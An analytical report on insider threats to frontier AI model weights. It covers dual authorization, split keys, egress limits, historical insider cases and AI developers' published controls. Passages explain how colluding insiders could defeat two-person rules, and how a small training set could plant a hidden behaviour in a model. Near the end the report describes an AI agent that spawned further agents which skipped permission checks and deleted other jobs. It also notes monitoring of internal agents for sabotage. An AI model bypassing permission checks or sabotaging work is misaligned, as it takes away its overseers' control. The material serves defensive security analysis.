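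On the earlier assumptions, and if people turn hostile independently, the yearly chance of at least one hostile insider among the 30 is 3 per cent. The chance of at least two is about 0.04 per cent, roughly 70 times lower. With the shared grievances described earlier, the average chance of at least two rises to about 0.13 per cent, and in a bad year it is 1.2 per cent.

Thiergart and colleagues want the two-person rule to apply to covered models and the keys that protect them, partly because private vetting is limited. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian at SenL-5.

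Requiring a custodian's approval helps if custodians are less likely to turn hostile than other staff. It also shrinks the pool of approvers. If only six of the 30 staff are custodians and the system always picks one of them, an insider whose partner is a custodian has a better chance of drawing that partner than if the system could pick any of the other 29. If neither conspirator is a custodian, they can't complete the operation.

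### How two people could collude

Suppose exactly two of the 30 are working together. One of them asks to copy the weights, and the system picks the approver at random from the other 29. The chance that it picks the partner is 1 in 29, or about 3.4 per cent. If the requester can choose the approver, he can pick his partner, and requiring approval won't stop them.

Random selection also fails if the requester can keep trying. After 20 requests, the chance that the system has picked his partner at least once is about 50 per cent. An honest approver ought to refuse the first request and report it, but the requester may be able to avoid showing it to an honest approver. He could, for example, submit a harmless request, wait to see who is picked to approve it, and add the theft only if it is his partner. The system should therefore lock the contents of a request before it picks the approver, and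 flag withdrawn requests for investigation.

The guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the people who approve requests, to reduce the risk of collusion. But if the rota is predictable, an insider could wait until an accomplice is on shift.

An attacker who has stolen two employees' accounts can make a request from one and approve it from the other, without anyone colluding. RAND recommends a 24-hour delay for changes to sensitive code, partly to stop an attacker from doing this while both employees are asleep.

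### Splitting a key

Most dual authorization depends on software that blocks an action until it has two approvals. An administrator who can change that software may be able to remove the rule. Splitting a cryptographic key enforces a similar rule mathematically. Thiergart and colleagues accept either approach.

In *k-of-n* key sharing, a company divides a key into *n* shares and gives one to each of *n* people. Any *k* of them can rebuild the key, but *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979.

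The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The company picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 3*x* + 7, and gives each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone can draw a line from her point to any number on the axis, so she can't tell which number is the key.

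The company can require three people by using a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. To require *k* people, it uses a curve whose equation has *x*^(*k* − 1) as its highest power. Real systems use very large numbers and a special form of arithmetic, so that fewer than *k* points don't narrow down the possibilities.

The choice of *k* is a compromise between theft and loss. A low *k* lets a small group steal the key, while a high *k* means that a few lost shares make it unrecoverable. Suppose five people hold shares. Each has a 2 per cent chance of turning hostile in a year and a 2 per cent chance of losing the share, all independently:

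| Shares needed | Enough hostile holders to steal the key | Too many lost shares to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | Almost 0% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | Almost 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost 0% | 9.6% |

In this example, 3 of 5 is a sensible choice. A company that can replace lost shares quickly could safely require more.

Split keys protect stored copies, but not the decrypted copies on machines that run the model. Anyone who controls the machine that rebuilds the key can also save the key and use it later without the other holders. Rebuilding the key inside sealed hardware would prevent this. At the invented company, splitting the key would stop each of the four key holders from acting alone, but would not restrict the other 26 people with high access.

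### Approval without checking

Dual authorization also assumes that the second person checks each request before approving it. Suppose an approver receives 50 requests a week and needs 20 minutes for each one. That comes to almost 17 hours a week, on top of her own job. If nearly all the requests are harmless, she'll probably start to approve them after a glance.

Careless approval may be a greater danger than collusion. Suppose honest approvers miss one harmful request in ten. A hostile insider then has a 10 per cent chance of success without a partner. On the assumptions used above, the yearly chance that someone turns hostile and gets one request past a careless approver is about 0.3 per cent. The chance that two people turn hostile and the system then happens to pair them is about 0.0015 per cent, or 200 times lower.

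A company can help approvers check each request carefully by reducing the number of requests. Few people need to make a full copy of the weights, and RAND recommends that each approval cover only a fixed number of copies. The company can also occasionally send approvers test requests that they should refuse, and count how many they approve.

RAND requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code from SL3 up, and stresses that nobody must be able to get round the rule. But many code systems have a command that forces a change through without review, and an engineer may also be able to bypass the review software by editing the files directly on the machine.

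### Emergency access

Companies also create exceptions on purpose, like the emergency powers of the invented company's on-call engineers. This is called *break-glass* access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of protection, a few people may be able to reach all the encryption keys in an emergency or for legal reasons. Some of these people work in departments with little technical knowledge, such as the legal team, which makes them easier to deceive.

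An attacker may also be able to cause the emergency. RAND describes how he could disrupt an important service, hoping that staff would bypass their own defences to restore it, for example by connecting an outside device to an isolated network.

Emergency access doesn't have to include permission to copy weights. An engineer who finds a fault at night may need to restart the service or restore the previous software version. A company could let one person do these things from a fixed menu and still require two people for anything that exports weights or runs new code. If it allows wider access, it should alert several people at once and review the session afterwards. An alert won't recover a stolen file, so an egress limit should stay in place throughout the emergency.

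### Two people in the room

A second person in the room can stop a technician from pulling out a drive or attaching a device to a server, which approval software can't do. RAND gives the example of attackers who posed as night cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. They installed keystroke recorders on the bank's computers as part of an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Installing them would have been much harder with a member of staff watching.

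The draft SL5 Standard extends this protection to a Red Zone's offices as well as its machine rooms by requiring two authorised people to be present in the zone at all times. The rule matters most around machines that run the model, because the weights there are decrypted.

The second person has to pay attention and understand the work. A security guard might see a technician replace a part without knowing that the part contains weights. If one colleague leaves for ten minutes, the other is alone with the machines.

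Random pairing gives less protection here than it does for a request to copy weights. Suppose two of the company's six technicians are colluding and the company pairs its technicians at random. On any shift that one of them works, he has a 1 in 5 chance of being paired with the other. Over ten such shifts, the chance that they are paired at least once is about 89 per cent. They can do honest work until then, so there is no suspicious request for anyone to report. At SL4, RAND's rule is that even a pair needs further approval to enter, which helps by involving a third person.

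Having two people beside the server also doesn't stop commands sent from elsewhere. If an administrator can copy the weights from her desk, those two people will see nothing unusual.

### Sabotage is a different problem

An insider who can't copy a model may still be able to alter or delete it. Security specialists distinguish three properties of data: *confidentiality* (which theft violates), *integrity* (nobody has changed the data without permission) and *availability* (the company can use the data when it needs to). RAND studied only theft. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect all three properties, and also worry about AI models that might sabotage research.

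An egress limit does not protect against sabotage, because a saboteur does not have to send out much data. A command that deletes 2 terabytes may be only a few words long. An insider might be able to add a hidden behaviour to a model by bringing in only a small set of training examples.

The damage from deletion is relatively easy to limit. If the company keeps backups that no one can access alone, it loses only the work done since the last backup. But each backup is another copy that a thief could take, so the company has to guard it as carefully as the original.

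Some measures against theft make deletion easier. In a 5-of-5 split, any one holder can make the key unrecoverable by destroying their share. RAND's SL5 policy of no key recovery carries a similar risk if one person holds the only key. A 3-of-5 split requires three people to cooperate to steal or destroy the key.

Alteration is harder to detect, because the model continues to work. A company can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, a short number that changes if even one weight does, and then compare each working copy's fingerprint with the record. RAND recommends such checks for the software that protects the weights, and notes that companies could use them more widely.

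A fingerprint can't reveal a change that someone made before the company recorded the fingerprint. The weights change constantly during training, so the company has to rely on a second person to check the code and the data. This is harder than reviewing a request to export the weights, which is unusual enough to attract attention. A training set of 100,000 examples might contain only a few hundred harmful ones, and each might look innocent by itself.

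The damage also differs in how far it can be undone. A company can restore a deleted model from a backup, but it can't recall a stolen one. It can replace an altered model once it discovers the change, but by then customers or its own researchers may have relied on the model for months.

### The loss that remains under each control

No single control covers every route. An egress limit restricts what can leave over the network, and a second person in the room helps stop someone from physically carrying the weights out. If a company uses both and requires two people to approve each copy, a lone insider has to defeat at least one of these controls, but two well-placed insiders might still take a whole model.

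| Control | Loss it caps | Assumption needed | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing alone | None | None | Every model the insider can reach |
| A compartment for each model | Theft is limited to one model | Different people staff each compartment | One model, possibly the most valuable |
| Egress limit | Amount that can leave by network each day | The model is much larger than legitimate output, even after compression | Whatever leaves before detection, and anything carried out by hand |
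| Dual authorization | Copying by one person | The approver is independent and checks each request, and nobody can bypass the rule | A whole model if two people collude or the approver is careless |
| *k*-of-*n* split key | Decryption of stored copies by fewer than *k* people | The rebuilt key stays inside protected hardware | Copies already decrypted for use, or everything the key protects if *k* holders collude |
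| Two-person presence | Physical theft by one person | The second person watches and understands the work | A whole model if the pair colludes, and anything done remotely |
| Backups and fingerprint checks | Lasting damage from deletion or later alteration | No single person can change all the backups or the recorded fingerprints | Work since the last backup, and changes made before the company recorded the fingerprint |

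## What do past insider cases show?

The invented company's figures rest on assumptions about how often people turn hostile and how much each can take. Real cases give a rough check on those assumptions. Two involve leaked model weights, and the others involve AI trade secrets, intelligence documents and the design of the atomic bomb.

### Weights that leaked through outside recipients

Meta required outsiders to apply for access to LLaMA, which ended up on BitTorrent. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta decided applications case by case and considered people from academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Within days of Meta announcing the model, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that the AI researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared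 the leaked files with Meta's official copy and found them identical.

The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Researchers kept their copies on their own machines, so Meta could not slow or inspect transfers from them.

Journalists did not identify the leaker at the time. An approved researcher is the obvious suspect, but Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, so the leaker may never have had permission. It is also unclear how many people had the same access. In June 2023, two senators from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment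 that it controlled, either of which would have let researchers use the model without being given the file.

Meta had little success in limiting the loss. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research, and it sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the model. One copy on GitHub, a code-sharing site, went offline, but the model was also shared over BitTorrent, where users download files from one another and there is no central site to shut down.

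A second leak followed in early 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had trained the model to start work with a few selected customers, although Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly".

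The leak harmed Mistral less than it might have, because the model was old and Mistral had built it on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published. The leaked copy was also compressed, but according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it still matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most of the early tests that users ran.

Mistral's copy also carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a file. A watermark can help a company find out whose copy leaked, which may deter some people from leaking.

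Mistral gave its model to fewer recipients than Meta did, but the model still leaked. Extensive vetting might not have helped either. If Mensch's account is right, the leaker was enthusiastic about the model, and a search for debts or foreign contacts would not have revealed that.

### Trade secrets taken by AI engineers

Linwei Ding's case involved no outside recipient. Google hired him in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A second indictment in 2025 raised the number to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

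The files described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them and the software that distributes work across thousands of them. The trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights, although Ding's job also gave him access to confidential information about the AI models that ran on these systems.

Google already monitored file transfers from its network, but Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop. He then saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them.

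At Ding's trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. At about 3 kilobytes a page, that is 6 megabytes of plain text. With an egress limit of 100 kilobytes a second, it would take one minute to transfer, while a 2-terabyte model would take 231 days. Ding's success is therefore a poor guide to how easily an engineer could take a large model over a network with a strict limit, though it is a much better guide to the theft of research secrets.

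Prosecutors alleged that Google had restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs required them. The defence countered that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Both sides may be partly right, because the defence was describing many of the documents, not all. If its figure is correct for even a few important documents, Google had not meaningfully restricted access to them.

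Google's systems did eventually detect Ding, but only after a later upload, on 2 December 2023. The sequence of events that month shows how an investigation can stop too early:

1. On 8 December, Ding told a Google investigator that he had saved the files as a record of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted them, and did not mention the earlier uploads.
2. On 14 December, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned on 26 December.
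3. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had spoken at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.
4. On 6 January, the day before his flight, the FBI searched his home.

The records Google needed had existed since May 2022, but it searched them only after learning about the conference, 19 months after the first upload. If it had searched them on 8 December, it would have found the theft three weeks earlier. Security camera footage then showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

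The two sides also dispute how much Google lost. Prosecutors' experts testified that the documents would let a rival skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer. A defence expert, Steve Novak, accepted that some of the documents would be valuable to competitors but said nobody could copy Google's data-centre technology from them, as Miller (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. The defence also argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

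In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge sentenced him on 1 September to just under a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

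In August the judge found the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called them "systematic" and "brazen". If the first description is fair, the case is more worrying for other companies, because a disorganised thief avoided detection for over a year, and a professional might also have avoided the investor conference.

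The case of Xuechen Li is much less certain. His former employer xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued him in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li, one of its first engineers, sold about $7 million of company shares and resigned three days later. The company also alleged that he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets about its Grok chatbot and tried to hide the theft.

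xAI sued OpenAI as well. A judge dismissed that case for good in June 2026, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal confidential information, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) mentions source code among the material xAI originally accused OpenAI of misusing. The dismissal concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it did not settle what Li took, and nothing in these reports establishes that he took weights.

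Even so, if xAI's allegations are true, a shorter access list might well have included Li. A company's first engineers often built its systems and know them best, so they are likely to keep their access when the company removes other people's.

### Snowden and the NSA's promised cut

Edward Snowden was a contractor in Hawaii who worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. That job gave him the kind of indirect access that a list of authorised readers can leave out.

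Snowden copied about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). He averaged roughly 5,000 a day. The public learned of the theft in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing stories based on the documents.

ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reports that the agency's director, Keith Alexander, soon said it was cutting its system administrators by about 90 per cent, from 1,000 to 100, though "not fast enough". Machines would take over much of the data transfer and network security. He argued that further breaches would be less likely if fewer people could see highly sensitive information.

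A government agency was about to test narrowing access on a large scale, with a 90 per cent cut in the number of people who had it. The true reduction might have been smaller, because anyone who could change the new automated systems on their own should also have been counted.

The promised cut was part of a broader programme called Secure the Net, which eventually contained 40 measures. One put two-person controls on data centres and machine rooms, so that nobody could enter alone. Two others were meant to reduce the number of people with *privileged access* (more access than ordinary work on a system requires) and the number of *data transfer agents* (people who may use removable media to carry data between systems). In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, Schneier quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler's observation that these two measures targeted the kinds of access Snowden had.

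### What the auditors found in 2016

Congress asked the Inspector General to check whether the programme had worked. The auditors chose seven measures they considered especially important from the programme's 40, and visited four NSA sites between January and July 2016. They concluded that the NSA had not reduced either group.

Before Snowden's disclosures, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials told auditors that they had counted them in a manually maintained spreadsheet, which they no longer had. In the summer of 2013, the NSA removed privileged access from some users and made them reapply by email, with a reason. It reported the job complete in July 2013, but could not show the auditors how many users had privileged access before and after the change, or how many had lost it.

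The number of privileged users rose steadily after the new enrolment system began. The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the NSA should have used its first reliable count as the starting point for reductions, but the agency had instead reported that count as a reduction.

Much the same happened with data transfer agents. The NSA kept their names on a list that became corrupted in the months before the breach. In January 2014, it told everyone who wanted the role to submit a new application. Officials compared the number of applications with their original guess at the number of agents, found there were fewer, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents then grew throughout the following year. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had meant to identify and vet the agents, not to reduce their number.

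The published version of the audit omits the figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the number of privileged users rose by 5 per cent or doubled. Some of the increase may also come from people who already had access but were slow to register. That would be less alarming than new permissions, but it would mean the first count was too low.

The unredacted parts also do not show whether Alexander achieved his 90 per cent cut in system administrators. Administrators are only one kind of privileged user, so the NSA may have had fewer of them in 2016 even if the total number of privileged users kept growing. The NSA did count its administrators, sort them into three tiers by the access their work required, and remove privileges from some people who did not need them. The Department of Defense Inspector General judged this part of the work successful.

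The NSA had only partly put two-person controls in place. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and no guidance on managing the keys. Open racks make a two-person rule much easier to defeat. The NSA had also not extended its stronger login checks to all high-risk users, or fully introduced software to monitor what privileged users did.

In June 2015, the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The auditors found that it had only partly carried out some of those 34. They blamed this on the lack of an overall plan. Officials had started work without deciding how to measure success.

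The NSA accepted the recommendations but defended its record, saying it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent and calling its progress a "good news story". It added that its work changed daily with world events, and that new policies and a computing system shared among intelligence agencies had changed how its staff worked. These changes are a plausible reason for the number of privileged users to rise. An AI developer that is hiring quickly and launching new products would face similar pressure.

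The NSA's attempt to cut its number of privileged users is the closest thing to a real test of narrowing access, but it mostly tested whether an organisation can do so. The number did not fall, so the episode provides no evidence about whether having fewer privileged users would have led to fewer thefts. It does show that a strong motive and a public promise are not enough to achieve a reduction. A company that wants to claim one needs a reliable count before it starts, a second count by the same method afterwards, and someone outside the security team to compare them.

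### Klaus Fuchs and the spy inside the core group

A company could correctly count the people with access to its model weights, limit access to essential staff, and still have a spy among them. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War, had a spy among its essential members.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied heavily on compartments. Most of the people who worked at its huge production plants did not know what they were helping to make. At the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted staff to discuss problems freely across technical fields. Access to the laboratory was strictly controlled, but scientists inside could learn a great deal about one another's work.

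Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with a group of British scientists. He had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first atomic bomb test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb.

Stricter compartments inside Los Alamos might have kept some information from Fuchs, but not the most important part, which was how the plutonium bomb worked. It used *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. Fuchs worked on implosion himself in the Theoretical Division, so denying him access to that information would have meant losing his help with the problem.

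Compartments also failed to contain what Fuchs had learned before. Earlier in 1944, he had worked in New York on a method of separating uranium, and he passed on information about that too. An employee who moves between compartments still remembers what he learned in the old one after his account there is closed. This matters less for weights, because the company can prevent further theft by withdrawing his access and checking that he has kept no copy.

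Vetting did not stop Fuchs either. British officials had received reports that he was a Communist, but they cleared him, and the Americans relied on their judgement. After the war, American codebreakers partly deciphered wartime Soviet messages and found the evidence that finally exposed him, which a private company would have had no access to. He confessed in January 1950.

Besides Fuchs, Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information about implosion from Los Alamos. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other's spying, and both had offered their help out of political conviction. Narrowing access excludes some people like them by chance, but it does not protect against those whose skills earn them a place in the smaller group.

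Requiring a second person's approval would have done little to stop Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, because a physicist can carry a design out in his memory. The rule is more promising for model weights, which a thief has to export as a file. Fuchs's case is therefore strong evidence against relying on a small, trusted group, but only weak evidence against requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights.

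### Why the cases can't measure the benefit

The time between the first theft and its discovery varied from days to years:

| Case | People with similar access | Time to discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Approved outside recipients, number unclear | Days | The leaker posted it publicly |
| Mistral | Staff of early customers, number unclear | Unclear | The leaker posted it publicly |
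| Ding | Disputed: a subset of staff, or over 160,000 for many documents | 19 months | Google learned of his investor pitch |
| Li (alleged) | Unclear | Unclear | xAI alleges a written admission |
| Snowden | About 1,000 system administrators | About 10 months | Newspapers published the documents |
| Fuchs | Other scientists in his field at Los Alamos | About 8 years | Codebreakers read Soviet messages |

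In three of the six cases, the material appeared in public. A thief who sells weights to a foreign government has strong reason to keep the theft secret, as does the buyer. Ding advertised his business to investors, and Fuchs might have escaped detection if the Soviet messages had stayed secret. The public record therefore over-represents leakers and careless thieves, and the people who worry AI developers most are the least likely to appear in it.

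A company that discovers a theft may also prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, because a trial would reveal weaknesses in its security and force it to discuss its secrets in court. The jury in Ding's case had to consider more than 100 documents in detail. Even a victim that wins may be disappointed with the result. According to a defence filing summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), the jury did not find 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets proven.

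A list of incidents also leaves out the groups that never leaked, so it can't show whether groups of 1,000 leak more often than groups of 30. Researchers would need to know the total number of groups of each size. They would also have to separate the effect of size from other factors. A company that narrows access usually improves its monitoring and vetting at the same time, so a fall in thefts could have several causes. Organisations with few privileged users may also hold more valuable secrets, and so attract more capable spies. In that case, a simple comparison could make narrowing access look useless even if it worked.

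None of the six cases lets us compare similar groups with and without narrowed access. To settle whether narrowing access reduces theft, a study would need to track the number of privileged users and the number of thefts at many organisations over many years. The NSA's missing spreadsheet suggests that the number of privileged users would be hard to get, even from an organisation with an exceptional reason to know it.

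A company can't learn much from its own record either, because thefts are rare. On the earlier assumptions, the invented company's group of 30 has about an 86 per cent chance of going five years without a hostile insider. If foreign recruiters have secretly raised each person's risk fivefold, the chance is still 47 per cent. Five years without a known theft are therefore weak evidence that recruiters haven't targeted the staff, and weaker still if some thefts go unnoticed.

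Individual cases can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how often it happens. One case is enough to show that monitoring software can miss a year of uploads, or that a spy can pass vetting and join the core group. The two leaks of weights show that a developer can lose control of a model through an organisation it does not manage.

A company can get better evidence by hiring testers to act as hostile insiders. It could give a tester an ordinary researcher's account, then an administrator's, and record how much of a dummy model the tester can take with each before anyone notices. Running the same test before and after a partition would show whether the partition reduces the amount one insider can take, a comparison the historical cases don't provide. The test would not measure how likely a real employee is to attempt a theft.

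## What do AI developers and regulators require today?

The leading AI developers have published many security goals and a fair number of controls, but very little evidence, such as results from simulated thefts, that the controls work. A goal might be to keep weights safe from thieves, and a control might be to require two people to approve every copy.

### Anthropic's controls in May 2025

In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic described some of its more than 100 new security controls. The two that matter most for employees who can reach the weights are two-party authorization and a limit on outgoing data. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, presents the first as established practice at other security-conscious organisations and the second as more unusual.

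Under two-party authorization, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. If the system enforced this on every route to the weights, no employee could take a copy of the weights without a second person's approval.

Anthropic made a weaker claim, that the theft of any one account would be less likely to expose the weights. It said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It did not say how many there were, or whether the person making a request can choose who approves it, which would let two conspirators approve each other's requests.

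An insider might also reach the weights by changing code. For code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic introduced cryptographic signatures on every change, named teams as owners of critical parts, and required extra reviews on "some changes". It also used Claude to help review routine changes. If any change to those systems could go through on Claude's review alone, the engineer who wrote it could act without another person's consent and would still count as someone with high access.

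Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary". It expected eventually to set them low enough that a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. Anthropic did not publish a figure, so an outsider can't tell whether copying out a 2-terabyte model would take half an hour or several years. Anthropic reported that setting the limits had already improved its ability to detect intrusions, because its engineers first had to find out what data was leaving and why. It also saw the limits as preparation for a time when it might have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

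There was little evidence that these controls worked. Outside auditors hired by Anthropic had examined an early design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also held several security certificates, ran simulated attacks, and had 5.2 per cent of its staff in security and related roles, just inside its planned range of 5 to 10 per cent. The staffing figure measures only effort. The audits are better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish their findings or say how far its testers got in the simulated attacks.

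The same report is relevant to the dispute over cloud providers. In it, Anthropic said that partners who run its models must have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, code review by several people, and approval before anyone gains access. These requirements are substantial, but Anthropic did not explain in the report how it checks that partners meet them.

### Which of the controls restrict insiders?

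Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls on weights. Four of them can restrict someone who already has legitimate access:

- limits on outgoing data
- approval by a second employee
- technical rules that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the secured area
- central monitoring for unusual activity

The other six mainly hinder outsiders and employees without access. They include lists of approved software and devices, hardware login keys, separation between networks, and a rule that rejects sensitive commands from unapproved locations. Anthropic also makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. An attacker who has stolen a login session therefore loses it within the hour, but a hostile employee who holds such an account can log in again.

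This balance fits the company's stated scope, which still excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to systems that process weights or can request it. Anthropic said that stopping them would need "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi took the new Responsible Scaling Policy, released the same month, to mean that Anthropic's security must now protect against insider threats. The policy recommends such protection for the whole industry once models are far more capable, but the *Risk Report* shows that Anthropic did not claim to have it.

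*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised under its old policy to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic dropped that promise, arguing that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. RAND's SL4 became a recommendation for the industry as a whole. GovAI notes that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

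Anthropic's own plans are now less binding. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets the goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments" and says the company will publicly grade its progress towards them.

### Fewer accounts with standing access

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, is the clearest sign that the company has narrowed access. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its employees were running far more AI agents than its older monitoring could handle.

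Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The results included:

- fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it
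- internal services that check each other's identity before they communicate
- fewer old configurations and shared services

Including automated accounts also makes it harder to steal weights indirectly through AI agents. Blocking all traffic except on approved routes is stricter than limiting transfer speed, but a thief can still try to use the approved routes.

How much the first measure reduces the high-access population depends on whether people who lost standing access can regain it without someone else's approval. Suppose 100 people have standing access and the company takes it away from 80, but lets them request access for a few hours at a time. The number who can act alone falls to 20 if a colleague must approve each request, but stays at 100 if the system grants requests automatically. Anthropic's two-party rule suggests that the first case is closer to the truth. Even then, all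 100 would remain "sophisticated insiders" under Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic announced that it had reduced privileged access, but it published no count of accounts before or after. The National Security Agency once made a similar announcement, and auditors later found that it could not show a reduction. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has made the same mistake, and moving 150 engineers shows that it is making a serious effort. But without the counts, outsiders have to take the reduction on trust.

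### What Anthropic's incidents reveal

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company again listed ten controls and again excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. It said no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop these attackers. It withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. Secrecy about a weakness is reasonable while the weakness exists, but it leaves readers unable to tell how often a given control applies.

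Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the problem to grow. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. As the company closes other ways to misuse or imitate its models, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Three incidents in the report test the company's controls more directly than its descriptions do, although none involved stolen weights.

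In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to its models. They could use Mythos Preview, then on restricted release, for about two weeks before anyone noticed. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. The interface let the contractors query the model but not copy it, as intended, but the delay in detecting them is a concern.

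The second incident lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, but in that period the filters did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access. According to ai.rud.is, the same setting switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught, so nobody saw a gap in the logs. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

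In the third incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use or these agents, and learned of them only when one deleted a large number of other jobs, probably by mistake. Secretly copying a file would not have caused such a visible disruption. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

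A documented control can therefore be off for eleven months or fail to cover a critical account. An outside check of whether two-party authorization applies everywhere would be more useful than another description of it.

### Evidence from tests of monitoring

Anthropic has published test results for a related control, the system that monitors its internal AI agents for signs of sabotage. In February 2026, it reported that one model was checking at least 10 per cent of agents' code edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees. The model flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarised these cases, and a researcher read around 20 full transcripts.

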